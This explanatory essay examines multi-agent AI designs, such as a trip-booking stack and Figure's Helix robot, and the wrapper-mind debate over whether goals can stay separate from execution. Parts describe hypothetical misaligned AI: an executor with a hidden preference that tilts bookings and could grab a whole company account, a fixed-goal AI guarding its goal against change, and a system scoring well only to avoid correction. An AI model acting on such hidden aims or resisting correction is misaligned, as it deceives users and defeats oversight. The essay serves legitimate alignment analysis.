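# Wrappers around opaque AI models, and whether setting goals can be kept separate from carrying them out

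## Models that set goals for other models: the background

Many AI systems now contain more than one trained model. One model works out what to do, another does it, and ordinary software passes messages between them and limits what each can access. This design is meant to put the goal in one model and the ability to pursue it in the other, but it is harder to tell whether the goal is actually where the design puts it.

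Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to arrange a trip. She has to be in Paris from 25 to 30 November, wants a quiet hotel and can spend 900 euros. A main model reads the request and writes tasks for several worker models. The search worker's task is to find flights and hotels that fit the dates and budget. The booking worker's task is to reserve the option that the main model picked from the results. A reporting worker turns the confirmations into an itinerary. Each worker sees its own task but not the whole conversation. Ordinary program code starts the workers, gives only the booking worker access to the payment service, and requests the user's approval before any payment.

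Real systems look much like this. Google publishes a sample travel agent for developers, Travel Concierge, which can run inside Gmail and Google Chat. The suggested test is an email telling the user to be in Paris on those same dates, followed by a request to plan the travel. According to an outside guide, also titled *Travel Concierge*, the sample contains more than twenty agents. A root coordinator routes requests to six groups, which handle inspiration, planning, booking and the stages before, during and after the trip. The booking group has separate agents for creating a reservation, choosing a payment method and processing the payment.

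The models in such a system are learned components, meaning that their behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. The code around them is the wrapper, which determines what each learned component has to work on, what it sees and what its outputs are allowed to do. The main model acts as the objective-setter, which decides what the system should achieve. It passes this goal through the goal channel, here a written note, to a worker. The worker is an executor, which receives a goal and chooses the actions. One model can hold both roles, as the main model does when it acts as an executor for the user.

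### What a trained model is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. The network first turns an input into a list of numbers, which then passes through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A language model's final output is a probability for every possible next piece of text. The lists of numbers in between are called vectors, and they hold what the network has computed so far.

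Developers train a neural network by starting with random weights, running the network on examples, measuring the error and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Language models first learn to predict text in this way. Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, usually comes afterwards and doesn't need example answers to copy. The network produces several answers to a request, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes the better-scoring answers more likely. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to request x, training adjusts the weights to raise the average r over the answers that the network itself produces. A model or program that gives these scores is called a grader, and its scores set the training objective.

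Three further terms describe what a system needs in order to act. A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, an action or a probability for each action. A world model predicts what will follow from an action. A planner searches through possible sequences of actions, uses a world model to predict where each would lead, and picks the sequence that ranks best by some goal. A booking worker that clicks on a fare is following a policy. If it avoids a forty-minute connection because the traveller would probably miss it, something in it is acting as a world model. If it compares whole itineraries, it is planning. Older chess programs keep the rules of the game, the search and the scoring of positions in separate pieces of code, whereas a language model uses one set of weights for all of these functions.

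A wrapper turns such a model into an agent by running it repeatedly. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of up to eight stages: perception, retrieval of information, reasoning, planning, choice of an action, execution, observation of the result, and reflection, which feeds the next round. In what the survey calls a monolithic design, one agent both plans and acts. In a planner-executor design, one agent plans and others carry out the steps, as in the trip example.

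Engineers call a trained network opaque, or a black box, when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot readily tell how it gets from one to the other. Anyone who has the file can print every weight, but the weights are unlabeled and there are too many to follow. *Introducing Helix 02*, the humanoid-robot maker Figure's announcement of its January 2026 control system, describes a network of ten million weights that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code for balance and movement. Engineers could search the old code for the line that made the robot shift its balance. The network has no such line, though researchers can recover some of its structure with effort.

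### Four features of an agent

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas list four features that one would expect any agent to have. Goals are what the agent tries to bring about. Implementation capacity is its ability to act in the world. Situational awareness is an understanding of the world that bears on its goals, and planning capacity is the ability to use that understanding to choose actions that further those goals. Planning capacity can then be treated as a function that takes a goal and a description of a situation and returns an action.

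People ordinarily have all four at once, but human arrangements often divide them among several parties. An employer who hires someone to build a website supplies the goal, as a design brief, and knows why the firm wants the site. The employee may know little about those reasons, but brings the skill, plans the work and has enough local knowledge to deal with problems as they come up. A doctor treating a patient in a coma is a more extreme case, since the goal comes from the patient's wishes and the doctor provides nearly everything else.

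The trip system resembles the website job. The user's goal reaches the booking worker through the main model's note. Planning happens twice, once when the main model divides up the trip and again when the worker works out how to complete a hotel's booking form. Awareness is also divided, since the main model has the whole request but only the worker has the information that the hotel requires a deposit. The power to act depends on the tools that the wrapper provides. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas claim only that agents with cleanly separate features are possible. They allow that the four features could be intertwined in a single model, and they leave open how hard it would be to build an agent that keeps them separate.

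### A goal in a written instruction

Stacks of models differ in how the goal passes from one model to the next. The trip system passes it as text written while the system runs, as do most products now called multi-agent systems.

Claude Code, a coding agent, is a well-documented example. As Anthropic describes it, the main model decides whether to delegate by comparing the work with a short description of each available subagent. It then writes a message summarising the task. The subagent starts with a fresh context, without the earlier conversation or the files that the main model has read, and sends back a final report. A user can require a particular subagent by name, but the main model still writes the task.

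In its guide for developers who build on the same machinery, Anthropic calls this message the "only channel" from parent to subagent. The subagent also receives a standing prompt that defines its role and usually a file of project instructions, so it acts on text from several authors, including the parent that sets its objective. The wrapper can limit a subagent by withholding tools, or by checking each command before it runs and blocking, for example, any attempt to write to a database. By default, a subagent can start subagents of its own, down to three layers below the main conversation. The search worker in the trip example could therefore assign each district of Paris to a separate subagent, and would then be setting goals as well as carrying them out.

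Other systems divide the work between model and wrapper differently. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model draw up a graph showing which tasks must wait for which, and an ordinary scheduling program then executes the graph. This design was chosen partly because developers had found that some orchestrators did most of the reasoning themselves instead of handing out tasks. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system for turning mathematics into computer-checkable proofs, in which the orchestrator sets each sub-agent's role, instructions, background notes, files and choice of model. Sub-agents that work in parallel get separate sets of files to edit, but this is a convention that the software does not enforce. Two boundaries can therefore look identical on a diagram even if the software enforces only one of them.

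Designs of this sort are now standard in coding tools. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor as products that let a main agent delegate to sub-agents. It also measures how readily models delegate, using 166 workplace tasks with specialised sub-agents available. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on 154 of the tasks and MiniMax-M3 on 25, so the same wrapper can produce a hierarchy with frequent delegation or something close to a single agent, depending on the model inside. Personal assistants have also spread quickly. Zhu and colleagues report that in early 2026 millions of users began giving personal agents jobs such as travel planning, although not all of those agents are stacks.

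Research papers give a more conservative picture. Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 274 papers on agents and security and found that single-agent and monolithic designs still predominate, and that planner-executor is the most common multi-agent pattern. This count covers only one research field, so it is a poor guide to what companies ship.

The reasons for splitting the work are mostly practical. The programmer Simon Willison says the main value of subagents is that they keep long test outputs and similar material out of the main model's limited context. He adds that the main agent could debug or review its own work if it had enough context left. By his account, the work is divided to save context rather than to keep goals in one place.

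### A goal in a score

A grader never sends the executor a message. It scores the executor's answers during training, and the scores change the executor's weights. For tasks with no single right answer, developers now often have the grader work through a rubric, a list of criteria with weights attached. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward:

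r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Here s(cₖ, x, y) is the score of answer y to request x on criterion cₖ, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose a travel company trains a booking model with a weight of 5 for staying within budget, 3 for arriving before noon and 2 for a clear summary. An evening flight that is within budget and clearly summarized scores 5 + 0 + 2 = 7 out of 10, and training makes bookings like it more likely than bookings that score 6.

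*Rubricon* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored answers against automatically written rubrics while the researchers trained another company's model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the scores. They trained it once with their own rubrics and once with those of a rival method, keeping everything else the same. To compare the results, they sampled three answers to each of a set of medical questions not used in training, and the same Gemini model scored them against criteria written by physicians.

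The grader may itself be a product of such training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models score sample answers, the developers take the median score for each criterion, and a smaller model is trained by reward to reproduce those scores. The smaller model then grades the model that the developers actually want to train, so the objective passes through two rounds of learning.

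This channel differs from the written one in when a change takes effect. The main model in the trip example can give the booking worker a different task tomorrow by writing a different note. Changing a rubric after training has ended does not affect the trained model until someone trains it again.

### A goal in a vector

In some robots, one network passes the goal to another as a list of numbers. Figure's *Helix*, the company's account of its February 2025 system, describes this arrangement in the most detail. System 2, a vision-language model with seven billion weights, takes in camera images and a command such as "Pick up the desert item". Seven to nine times a second, it condenses the relevant information into a single vector. System 1, a much smaller network with eighty million weights, takes in the latest vector and issues movement targets 200 times a second. It also receives the same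 images and robot-position readings as System 2, so it relies on much more than the vector.

A route of this kind is a latent channel, which means it consists of internal model vectors that people cannot read directly. Figure trains Helix's two networks together on recorded demonstrations. When the robot's movements differ from the recorded ones, the correction passes back through Helix's vector into System 2. This training determines what the numbers in the vector stand for, and no engineer chose their meanings.

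Helix 02 keeps this design. System 2 produces what Figure calls "latent goals" for System 1, and the balance network described earlier turns System 1's targets into motor commands a thousand times a second. Figure announced a further version, Helix 2.5, in September 2026 (Eastmoney, *具身智能短板补齐？*, 2026). NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 robot model also feeds vectors from a vision-language model into a second network that generates the movements (NVIDIA, 2025).

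### The line on the diagram

The diagram of each system has a line between the main model and the booking worker, the grader and the model in training, or System 2 and System 1. In the trip system, the line marks a real boundary in the software, and an engineer can list every message that crosses it. But the list doesn't show whether the booking worker has any aim besides the one in its note, or whether a new note would redirect everything it does. It also doesn't show whether someone could change the main model's idea of a good trip without changing what the model knows about Paris. These are different questions, and each needs a definition of separation precise enough to test.

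Figure lists "separation of concerns" among the advantages of Helix, because its engineers can work on System 1 and System 2 independently. In the same announcement, Figure describes training the two systems jointly. This leaves open whether the trained system has a boundary in the same place as the diagram, which shows two boxes connected by an arrow.

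## The idea of a fixed goal wrapped around general abilities

One theory is that a very capable AI would also keep its goal separate from its abilities internally, however its engineers designed it. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist called such an AI a wrapper-mind in *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022). Unlike the wrapper in the trip example, which is ordinary code, the wrapper in a wrapper-mind is part of the mind itself and could be there even if nobody designed it.

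### One goal in charge of everything else

In an earlier post from the same year, nostalgebraist described the structure as a set of assumptions that writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) tended to take for granted. Under these assumptions, the AI has one terminal goal, which it pursues for its own sake, and nothing inside the AI ever changes this goal. The outermost loop of its thinking searches for whatever serves the goal best and decides which abilities to use and when, or at least the AI behaves as though such a loop existed.

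Each ability may have a narrower aim. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, the stock example in this literature, and also plays chess well. Its chess routine aims at winning games, and this routine explains its wins, since a wish for paperclips gives no hint about which piece to move. The outer loop only decides that a game is worth playing. Control runs one way, so the loop directs the chess routine but nothing the AI learns from chess can revise the goal. In symbols, the AI chooses the action a that maximises

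E[U(outcome) | a, K]

where K is everything it knows and U is the value it places on each outcome. Learning changes K and leaves U alone.

Writers had often argued that an AI with a fixed goal would protect it, because an AI that wants paperclips can foresee that it would make fewer paperclips if it wanted staples instead. As nostalgebraist pointed out, this explains why the structure would last once it existed, but not why training would produce it.

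Human beings are nostalgebraist's counterexample. People became far more capable than other apes, and their goals change all the time. A child who loves spaceships at eight may study astronautical engineering at eighteen and do research in theoretical physics at thirty, even though the eight-year-old neither understood nor approved of the later interests. A wrapper-mind would keep pursuing the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship forever, however intelligent it became. People can plan towards distant ends, such as entering a chess tournament to win the money to rent a car to fetch milk, but they use this skill for whichever goal they have at the time. The example shows that broad ability doesn't require a wrapper-mind's structure, though AI training could still lead there by a route that evolution didn't take.

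### The argument that training leads there

Thane Ruthenis, in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, offers an answer to the question of origins. It applies to any greedy process, meaning one that improves a system in small steps, each in whatever direction raises the score at that moment. Neural networks learn this way, and Ruthenis counts evolution as well. If R is the score, the argument has four premises:

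1. Training corrects a system when it scores badly on R, so it tends towards systems that need little correction.
2. If the training environments are varied enough, every substitute for R comes apart from R in at least one of them. Only a system that aims at R itself does well in all of them.
3. Some environments offer few resources or poor odds. Any other goal the system has will sooner or later cost it points there, and training removes that goal, faster the more it distracts.
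4. Training also penalises each missed chance to gain resources that would help with R.

Ruthenis concludes that training pushes a system towards pursuing R alone, as hard as it can. But Ruthenis expects real training to stop short of this, as evolution did with people, and to aim the system at some approximation of R. The conclusion doesn't apply to simple tasks, since a calculator gets its sums right without pursuing anything.

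The premise about correction is true, but pursuing R is only one way to avoid being corrected. One reply describes a system that has a different goal and scores well on R because a low score would interfere with that goal. It scores the same as a system whose goal is R, so training can't favour one over the other.

A system can also escape correction by never doing the things that would trigger it. Reward training scores only what the network does, so its current habits affect what it learns next. Another example in the replies is a program that already plays strong chess and now receives a reward of 1 for leaving its king exposed to enemy pawns, and 0 otherwise. If it exposes its king this way in one game out of a million and the developers train it on ten thousand games, the chance that any of those games earns the reward is about 1 percent, so the program will most likely go on protecting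 its king. The boat-racing game CoastRunners is a weaker example. The boat learned to circle in a lagoon instead of finishing the race, but as Ruthenis noticed, the game gave points for hitting objects, so the boat was doing what R rewarded.

Ruthenis gives a good answer to the chess case by pointing out that a program that never earns a reward also never improves at anything. To apply this to a system with its own aims, Ruthenis imagines a boat that aims to circle gracefully in a version of the boat race that rewards only winning. Better circles earn nothing extra and shorter ones save time, so the boat gets better at racing while its circling stagnates or disappears. A system that becomes very capable must have improved at something, and R determines what it improves at.

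The reply is that much of what a system learns in pursuit of R is useful for any aim. Better planning, for example, raises its score on R and also helps it achieve any other goals it has, so training reinforces planning whichever goal it serves. The critic also doubts that rewards at the end of each episode could produce an AGI at all. A baby reaching for a bottle corrects its arm by comparing the movement it intended with the one it made, and an AI that learned from its own intentions in this way could improve in ways that R doesn't reward. Ruthenis conceded that this kind of learning was unfamiliar and might matter a good deal.

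The premise about varied environments is harder to defend. Whenever training produces a system that doesn't pursue R, a defender can say that the environments weren't varied enough, but this makes the premise true by definition. Ruthenis accepts that the full result holds only in an ideal limit, and argues that real training approaches it. But more variety guarantees only more information about R, and a system could store that information, even the exact code that computes R, without adopting R as a goal.

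Ruthenis then restated the argument in terms of memory. A system that meets more kinds of situation than it can store rules for has to work out new ones, and training would shape the part that does this so that its rules always serve R. A critic asked why that part couldn't be a general tool that accepts any subgoal. The critic argued that once a system has worked out that it needs a fast boat to win a race, thinking about the race only distracts it from building the boat. Such a tool would appeal to anyone designing a stack of models, because it is roughly what an executor should be, but the idea that training would produce one is a guess. Ruthenis agrees that the tool would be flexible, but expects training to strengthen it only when the system uses it for something close to R.

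Values that depend on context challenge the premise about distraction. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two of the researchers behind shard theory, commented on nostalgebraist's follow-up. Turner thinks of a value as an influence on decisions that only some situations activate. A parent who claims to love a child unconditionally may have second thoughts on hearing of a machine that could turn the child's mind into Napoleon's. Turner thinks the love hasn't changed and the parent has only learned where it applies. Pope expects specialisation inside a learning system to produce many possible subagents without clear boundaries, whose values conflict and shift. If they are right, a stray value that is inactive when resources are scarce doesn't hinder the system in those situations, so training creates no pressure to remove it. Ruthenis accepts that such collections of values are a real stage of development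 but denies that they are the last one.

Nobody in this exchange ran an experiment. Ruthenis makes a reasonable case that varied training exerts some pressure towards R, but the case for a single fixed goal at the top is much weaker.

### What an advanced mind is, and what it might build

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, thought nostalgebraist had conflated two claims. The first is that advanced minds, or human values, have the wrapper-mind structure. Nesov agrees with nostalgebraist that human values don't, and that an AGI sufficiently like a person needn't either. The second is that advanced minds would eventually build wrapper-minds or become them, because an agent with a settled goal uses resources most efficiently. He thinks people would also have good reason to do this if they could get the goal right, but an AGI with different values might build a wrapper-mind that people would find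 disastrous.

A mind with changing goals might also want to make them permanent so that it stops working against itself. One commenter on the earlier post imagined a woman who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. The woman and the wolf want different things, so each has a motive to restrain the other, and both might prefer a permanent compromise to endless sabotage. Turner was unconvinced by Nesov's claim about efficiency, at least for agents that try to maximise one function over every possible state of the world.

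Nostalgebraist's human counterexample does not count against Nesov's claim about building, since people with shifting goals routinely write programs with fixed ones. Similarly, in a stack of models like the one in the trip example, the main model can write a fixed goal into the booking worker's note without having a permanent goal of its own.

### A paperclip maximiser that has to ask

A commenter called Darcey tested the definition of a wrapper-mind by asking whether it covers a paperclip maximiser that has to learn from people what a paperclip is. The maximiser finds out that people use paperclips to hold sheets of paper together, so it has to make sure that people and paper continue to exist. If people begin clipping thicker stacks, it makes bigger clips. If they start using the word for something else, it makes that instead, which is why Darcey thinks the design would be a terrible idea.

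Whether the goal is fixed depends on what one counts as the goal. The instruction to maximise whatever people mean by "paperclip" stays the same, while the objects that the AI tries to produce change. Another commenter on nostalgebraist's post similarly said that many of people's values amount to doing what their friends or moral authorities do. Someone who follows a fixed rule for picking up values from others can look, from outside, as if their values drift.

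*AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) extends the point to almost every goal that people would want to give an AGI. It argues, while admitting that there is no proof, that nobody can write such goals down as a formula, so the AI will need a learned function u_θ(x). Here x is a state of the world and θ is the function's weights, typically trained on examples of states with their scores. Experience can then change the goal, for better or worse. If this is right, the goal box also contains a learned component and is as opaque as the box it directs.

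An AI whose goal can change isn't necessarily safer than one whose goal is fixed. Donald Hobson gives the example of an AI that maximises paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, and maximises staples from then on. His definition of a wrapper-mind requires a goal that doesn't depend on the AI's inputs, so this AI isn't one, but nobody could reason with it either.

### Acting as if there were a goal part

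Nostalgebraist's description is loose enough to include an AI that merely behaves as though it had the outer loop. That may be enough for someone worried about what an AI will do, but not for an engineer who wants to replace its goal.

The commenter interstice describes how a system could act like a wrapper-mind without being built like one. A mature civilisation of many minds might bargain its way to a settled policy and then act just like a wrapper-mind with some complicated goal, although no part of it contains that goal. Similarly, physicists can say that a thrown ball obeys Newton's laws from moment to moment, or that its whole path makes a quantity called the action stationary (usually a minimum). Both descriptions give the same path, and no part of the ball computes the action.

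Suppose a system trained on thousands of games wins at a kind it has never seen. Ruthenis infers from this behaviour that the system must contain a general representation of winning, from which it derives a goal for each new game. A critic suggests that a collection of learned cues would produce the same behaviour. For example, armed players in red and blue suggest a shooting game, so the system tries shooting at the other team and sees whether that works. If winning instead means standing still for thirty seconds, a system with a general representation of winning would also have to find that out by trial.

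The difference can still matter in a new situation. An animal that eats when hungry, flees predators and cares for its young behaves much as if it wanted to spread its genes. Suppose it learned that it could clone itself. An animal whose actual goal was to spread its genes would start cloning, while one with separate drives for food, safety and offspring would carry on as before. An observer couldn't have told the two apart from their ordinary behaviour, and the same difficulty affects any attempt to infer goals from behaviour.

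In an engineered wrapper, the goal is at least in a known place in the code. The commenter lc objected that anyone could build a wrapper-mind in a few lines of code, by writing a program that repeatedly queries an oracle (a machine that can answer any question) for the command that will lead to the most paperclips, and then runs that command. An engineer could change that program's goal by replacing the word "paperclips" with "staples".

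Pope agreed that this would work if the oracle already knew how to pursue any goal it was given, but he doubted that training would produce such an oracle. In his view, a system that learns to pursue many goals will by default have many goals, and replacing them all with the one in the program isn't trivial. Training on a single goal would instead give the system various shallow proxies for that goal. Editing the program changes the question the oracle receives but nothing inside the oracle.

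Some real systems have an engineered wrapper. Nostalgebraist mentions AlphaGo and its successors, Google DeepMind's game-playing programs, in which hand-written search code runs around a trained network. These networks also play well without the search, so the aim of winning must be in their weights as well as in the search. The trip system is a looser case. If training has given the booking worker a preference for one hotel chain, that preference doesn't appear in the worker's note or in the code around it.

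## What it means for goals and execution to be separate

A booking worker that favors one hotel chain still fits the diagram of the trip system. Whether its goal is separate from its execution depends on which of several properties "separate" refers to. The oldest account of these properties comes from engineers who wrote every line of their programs by hand.

### Barriers in written software

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing up a small program. The program takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end. It then prints all the results in alphabetical order. For example, *War and Peace* also appears as "and Peace War" and "Peace War and", so a reader can look it up under any of its words.

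Most programmers would divide this program by drawing a flowchart. One module reads the lines, others shift the words, sort the results and print them, and all of them share tables in memory. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one design decision from the rest. Only the storage module depends on how characters are packed into memory. The other modules request characters by line, word and position. If the programmers change the packing, they have to edit every module in the flowchart design but only the storage module in the alternative. Parnas called this principle information hiding.

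Harold Abelson and Gerald Jay Sussman's programming textbook, which Source Academy hosts online, uses the term abstraction barrier for a boundary that lets a programmer use or replace one part without knowing how the other works inside. In their example, a package for fractions can reduce 6/8 to 3/4 when a program creates the fraction, or store 6/8 and reduce it each time a program reads it. The program gets 3 and 4 in both cases, so the package's author can switch methods without changing any program that uses it.

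Parnas treated a module as a responsibility given to a programmer rather than a piece of the running program. He pointed out that the flowchart design and the information-hiding design could produce identical machine code, and that the boundaries between modules might not be visible in it. This did no harm because programmers made their changes in the source code, where the boundaries were plain. A trained network has only its weights, with no source code that gives the goal its own module. Developers who put a barrier around a network therefore can't assume that goals and execution are separate inside it.

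Parnas also thought it easy to confuse a good decomposition with a hierarchy. A hierarchy requires only that some parts depend on others, and never the reverse. Placing a planner above an executor creates a hierarchy, but the planner need not hide anything from the executor.

### What learning does to a barrier

Machine learning can weaken the barriers between software components even when engineers keep the components' code in separate files. Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued this in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), based on experience with prediction systems at Google. Engineers train a model when they can't express the behaviour they want as ordinary program rules. But a strict barrier needs a statement of what each side should do, and they don't have one.

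Their main example is a model with several inputs. Suppose a model predicts how much a traveller will like a hotel from its price, star rating and distance from the centre. If star ratings become less reliable, retraining may also change how the model uses price and distance, although nothing about those inputs has changed. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and apply it to training data and learning settings as well as inputs.

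The same thing can happen between two models. Suppose a search model overstates every price by 10 percent, and a booking model trained on its output has learned to correct for this. When the search team fixes the error, the booking model still applies its correction. It treats a 950-euro trip as costing about 864 euros and accepts it on a 900-euro budget. Each component works as its developers intended, but the combined system is worse than before the fix.

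One remedy is to freeze a version of the signal until someone has checked the new one. Another is to put a common interface, called a wrapper, around an opaque package so that it is easier to replace. The wrapper controls the format of what passes in and out, but two models with the same interface may still behave differently.

The CACE principle is too strong for a stack whose models have stopped learning. If the booking worker's weights are frozen, changing the main model's prompt does not alter them. The change may still produce notes of a kind that was rare in the worker's training data, and the worker may handle these badly. But frozen weights are at least one real barrier to the spread of changes, and a system in continual training lacks it.

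### Managers that hide rewards

Designers can also build a barrier into the learning process. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, from the early 1990s, Dayan and Hinton trained a hierarchy of simple programs to find a goal in a 32-by-32 maze. They divided the maze into quarters, then divided each quarter the same way, down to single squares. A program called a manager was responsible for each area and could command the manager below it to move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring area, or to search for the goal within the current one. Only the lowest level moved the agent through the maze.

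Two rules governed the hierarchy. Under one of them, reward hiding, a manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out a command, whether or not this helps the manager with its own task. A sub-manager that goes east as commanded earns its reward even if the goal is in the west. If it disobeys and finds the goal by luck, it earns nothing. This lets the lower levels become competent while the higher levels are still giving poor commands.

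Under information hiding, a sub-manager has no access to the command its manager received from above, and the level above the manager has no access to how the manager chose to carry it out. Each manager needs the agent's location only as precisely as the areas it gives commands about.

At first, a command is just another input to a sub-manager. It gets its meaning as the sub-manager learns which choices earn a reward when that input is present. The vector in Figure's Helix robot also gets its meaning through training. In the maze, however, the designers had decided what counted as carrying out "south", so a person could check whether a sub-manager had carried it out.

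The hierarchy learned more slowly than an ordinary learner at first because it wasted many moves on commands that were impossible or badly placed. It then became much faster, and the same thing happened after the researchers moved the goal. The hierarchy had also learned to carry out commands it didn't currently need, such as going east between two particular quarters, while the ordinary learner had concentrated on a single target. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either system, so the exact speeds don't mean much.

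Dayan and Hinton acknowledged that hiding information also had a drawback, since a sub-manager that knew the task two levels up could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. But if every sub-manager knew everything, each would face a problem as large as the whole maze, and the hierarchy would be pointless.

Their separation was also easier to maintain than separation between modern models. Each manager stored a separate value for every combination of place, command and action, so learning to go east didn't disturb what it had learned about going north. Later designs used neural networks as managers and workers. A network uses many of the same weights for every command, so learning one command can change how it carries out another.

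### Four properties

An executor is a policy π(a | s, g), which gives the probability of action a in situation s when the goal is g. The objective-setter supplies g. Let m stand for everything else about the objective-setter, including its instructions, reasoning and information about the user. The claim that goals and execution are separate could mean any of four things.

Separate roles means that one component produces the goal and another produces the actions. If h is the information that the objective-setter works from and σ is its way of choosing goals, the system has the form

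g = σ(h), then a is drawn from π(a | s, g)

A main model that reserves the hotel itself violates this separation, and so does a booking worker that decides the traveller should go to Lyon instead. The planner prompt in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) includes instructions not to execute the task or leave choices to the executor, but a model may not follow them. *Plover* (2026) describes a firmer separation, in which the executor offers only fixed operations such as clicking, typing and scrolling, so the task logic has to appear in the plan, where a person can read it. This works because the executor has almost nothing left to decide, so the design gives little guidance on separating the roles of two capable models.

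A single goal channel means that the objective-setter affects the executor only through g:

π(a | s, g, m) = π(a | s, g)

Goals and execution are separate if, given the situation and the goal, nothing else about the objective-setter affects the action. This is a case of noninterference, which ordinary software can sometimes enforce. A booking worker violates noninterference if it can open the main model's private notes file. The two models still have separate roles, but the main model can now influence the worker through the notes as well as through the goal.

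*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model system that hides information much as the maze hierarchy did. A planner divides a task into subtasks, and each executor receives its own instructions and the results it needs from earlier steps, but never the original task. The planner also writes tests for each result. If a result fails, the executor tries again with information about the failure. The written instruction is therefore only part of the goal that the planner passes on.

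Splitting a task in this way has mixed effects on accuracy. With GPT-4.1 as planner and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as executor, the system solved 40.5 percent of a set of hard programming tasks, compared with 36.5 percent for GPT-4.1 alone. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, it answered 64.6 percent of questions that required information from several documents, compared with 84.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 alone. The two arrangements differ in several ways, so these figures don't show how much of the loss comes from hiding the task.

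Retargetability means that changing the goal redirects the whole behaviour to the new goal. Let g(a) be the score of plan a by goal g, and let a_g be the plan that the executor picks when its goal is g. The executor is retargetable over a set of goals if, for every goal in the set,

g(a_g) ≥ max g(a) − ε

where the maximum is over the plans that the executor is able to find, and ε is the shortfall that the tester will accept. A booking worker violates this if it goes on choosing quiet hotels after the note has changed to "as close to the station as possible". It also does so if it changes the hotel but still picks flights to suit the old request. A worker that misses the best hotel because it can't read a Japanese website lacks a skill, which is a different fault. The definition always needs a set of goals and a tolerance, and a worker that is retargetable over hotel bookings may not be retargetable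 over anything else.

Neutrality means that the executor has no aims beyond the goal it is given. Suppose it ranks plans by

g(a) + λ · b(a)

where b is a private preference and λ is the weight that this preference carries. The executor is neutral if λ is zero, or if b is the same for every plan. Any other preference violates neutrality, even one that only breaks ties. A worker that picks its favourite chain only when two hotels suit the note equally well never costs the user a single point on g. But a short note leaves many hotels tied, so this worker would have a good deal to decide. A worker that takes the first suitable hotel on the list also breaks ties, but without favouring any particular outcome.

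Developers don't always want neutrality. A worker that refuses to pay with a stolen card, regardless of the instructions in its note, has an aim that did not come from the note, and most people would be glad that it does.

### A small private preference

Suppose the booking worker's λ is 0.5, and b is 1 for hotels in its favourite chain and 0 for all others. The table shows how the worker ranks three plans under two notes, one that makes the choice between the top two hotels close and one that gives a clear winner.

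| Plan | b | g, close choice | g + 0.5b | g, clear winner | g + 0.5b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent hotel | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chain hotel | 1 | 9.8 | 10.3 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Airport hostel | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When the choice is close, the worker picks the chain hotel, which scores 10.3 to the independent hotel's 10, even though the independent hotel fits the note better. When the independent hotel is clearly better, the worker picks it, as a neutral worker would. The worker's preference changes the outcome only when the chain hotel would otherwise be behind by less than half a point.

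A natural test is to swap the goal many times and check whether the worker always picks the best plan according to the new note. If the chain hotel's shortfall is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 points, about one swap in twenty reveals the worker's preference for the chain. If the tester accepts any plan within half a point of the best, no swap reveals it, and the worker is fully retargetable with ε = 0.5 even though it isn't neutral.

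A preference worth half a point hardly matters to a single traveller, but over thousands of bookings the chain would be chosen in nearly every close case. The larger problem is that the half-point limit holds only because b never goes above 1 in these tests. Suppose the worker, with the same preference, later has the chance to move a whole company's travel account to the chain, which offers much more of what it favours. If this plan scores 1 by the worker's note and 20 by its preference, the total is 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11, which beats a plan that fits the note perfectly.

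A real network may not contain a separate number for b, so testing for neutrality requires looking for a consistent bias in the model's choices or for some trace of the preference inside the model.

### CODA, a planner and executor that see the same screen

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CODA*, describe an agent that operates scientific software by looking at screenshots and using the mouse and keyboard. Its planner is Qwen2.5-VL, a general model with 32 billion weights. Its executor is UI-TARS-1.5, a model with 7 billion weights that specialises in operating computer interfaces. At each step t,

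p_t = Planner(m_{t−1}, o_{t−1}, o_t)

a_t = Executor(m_{t−1}, o_{t−1}, o_t, p_t)

Here p_t is the new plan, a_t is the action, o_t and o_{t−1} are the current and previous screenshots, and m_{t−1} is the history of earlier plans and actions. The executor gets all the planner's inputs plus the new plan.

The planner and executor have separate roles, but their abilities overlap. The planner is prompted to give an action with screen coordinates as well as a thought, as if it were going to do the clicking. The executor comes from a family of models that *UI-TARS* (2025) presents as complete agents, which take a user's task, break it into steps and write out thoughts before each action. The plans help, but the executor can complete some tasks without them. On tasks in four scientific programs, UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded in about 5 percent of attempts alone and about 21 percent with the fully trained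 planner.

Whether CODA has a single goal channel depends on what counts as the goal g. If g is only the latest plan, the earlier plans in the history are a second route from planner to executor. If g is the whole series of plans, those earlier plans are part of the goal channel, the screenshots belong to the situation s, and the formulas satisfy the definition.

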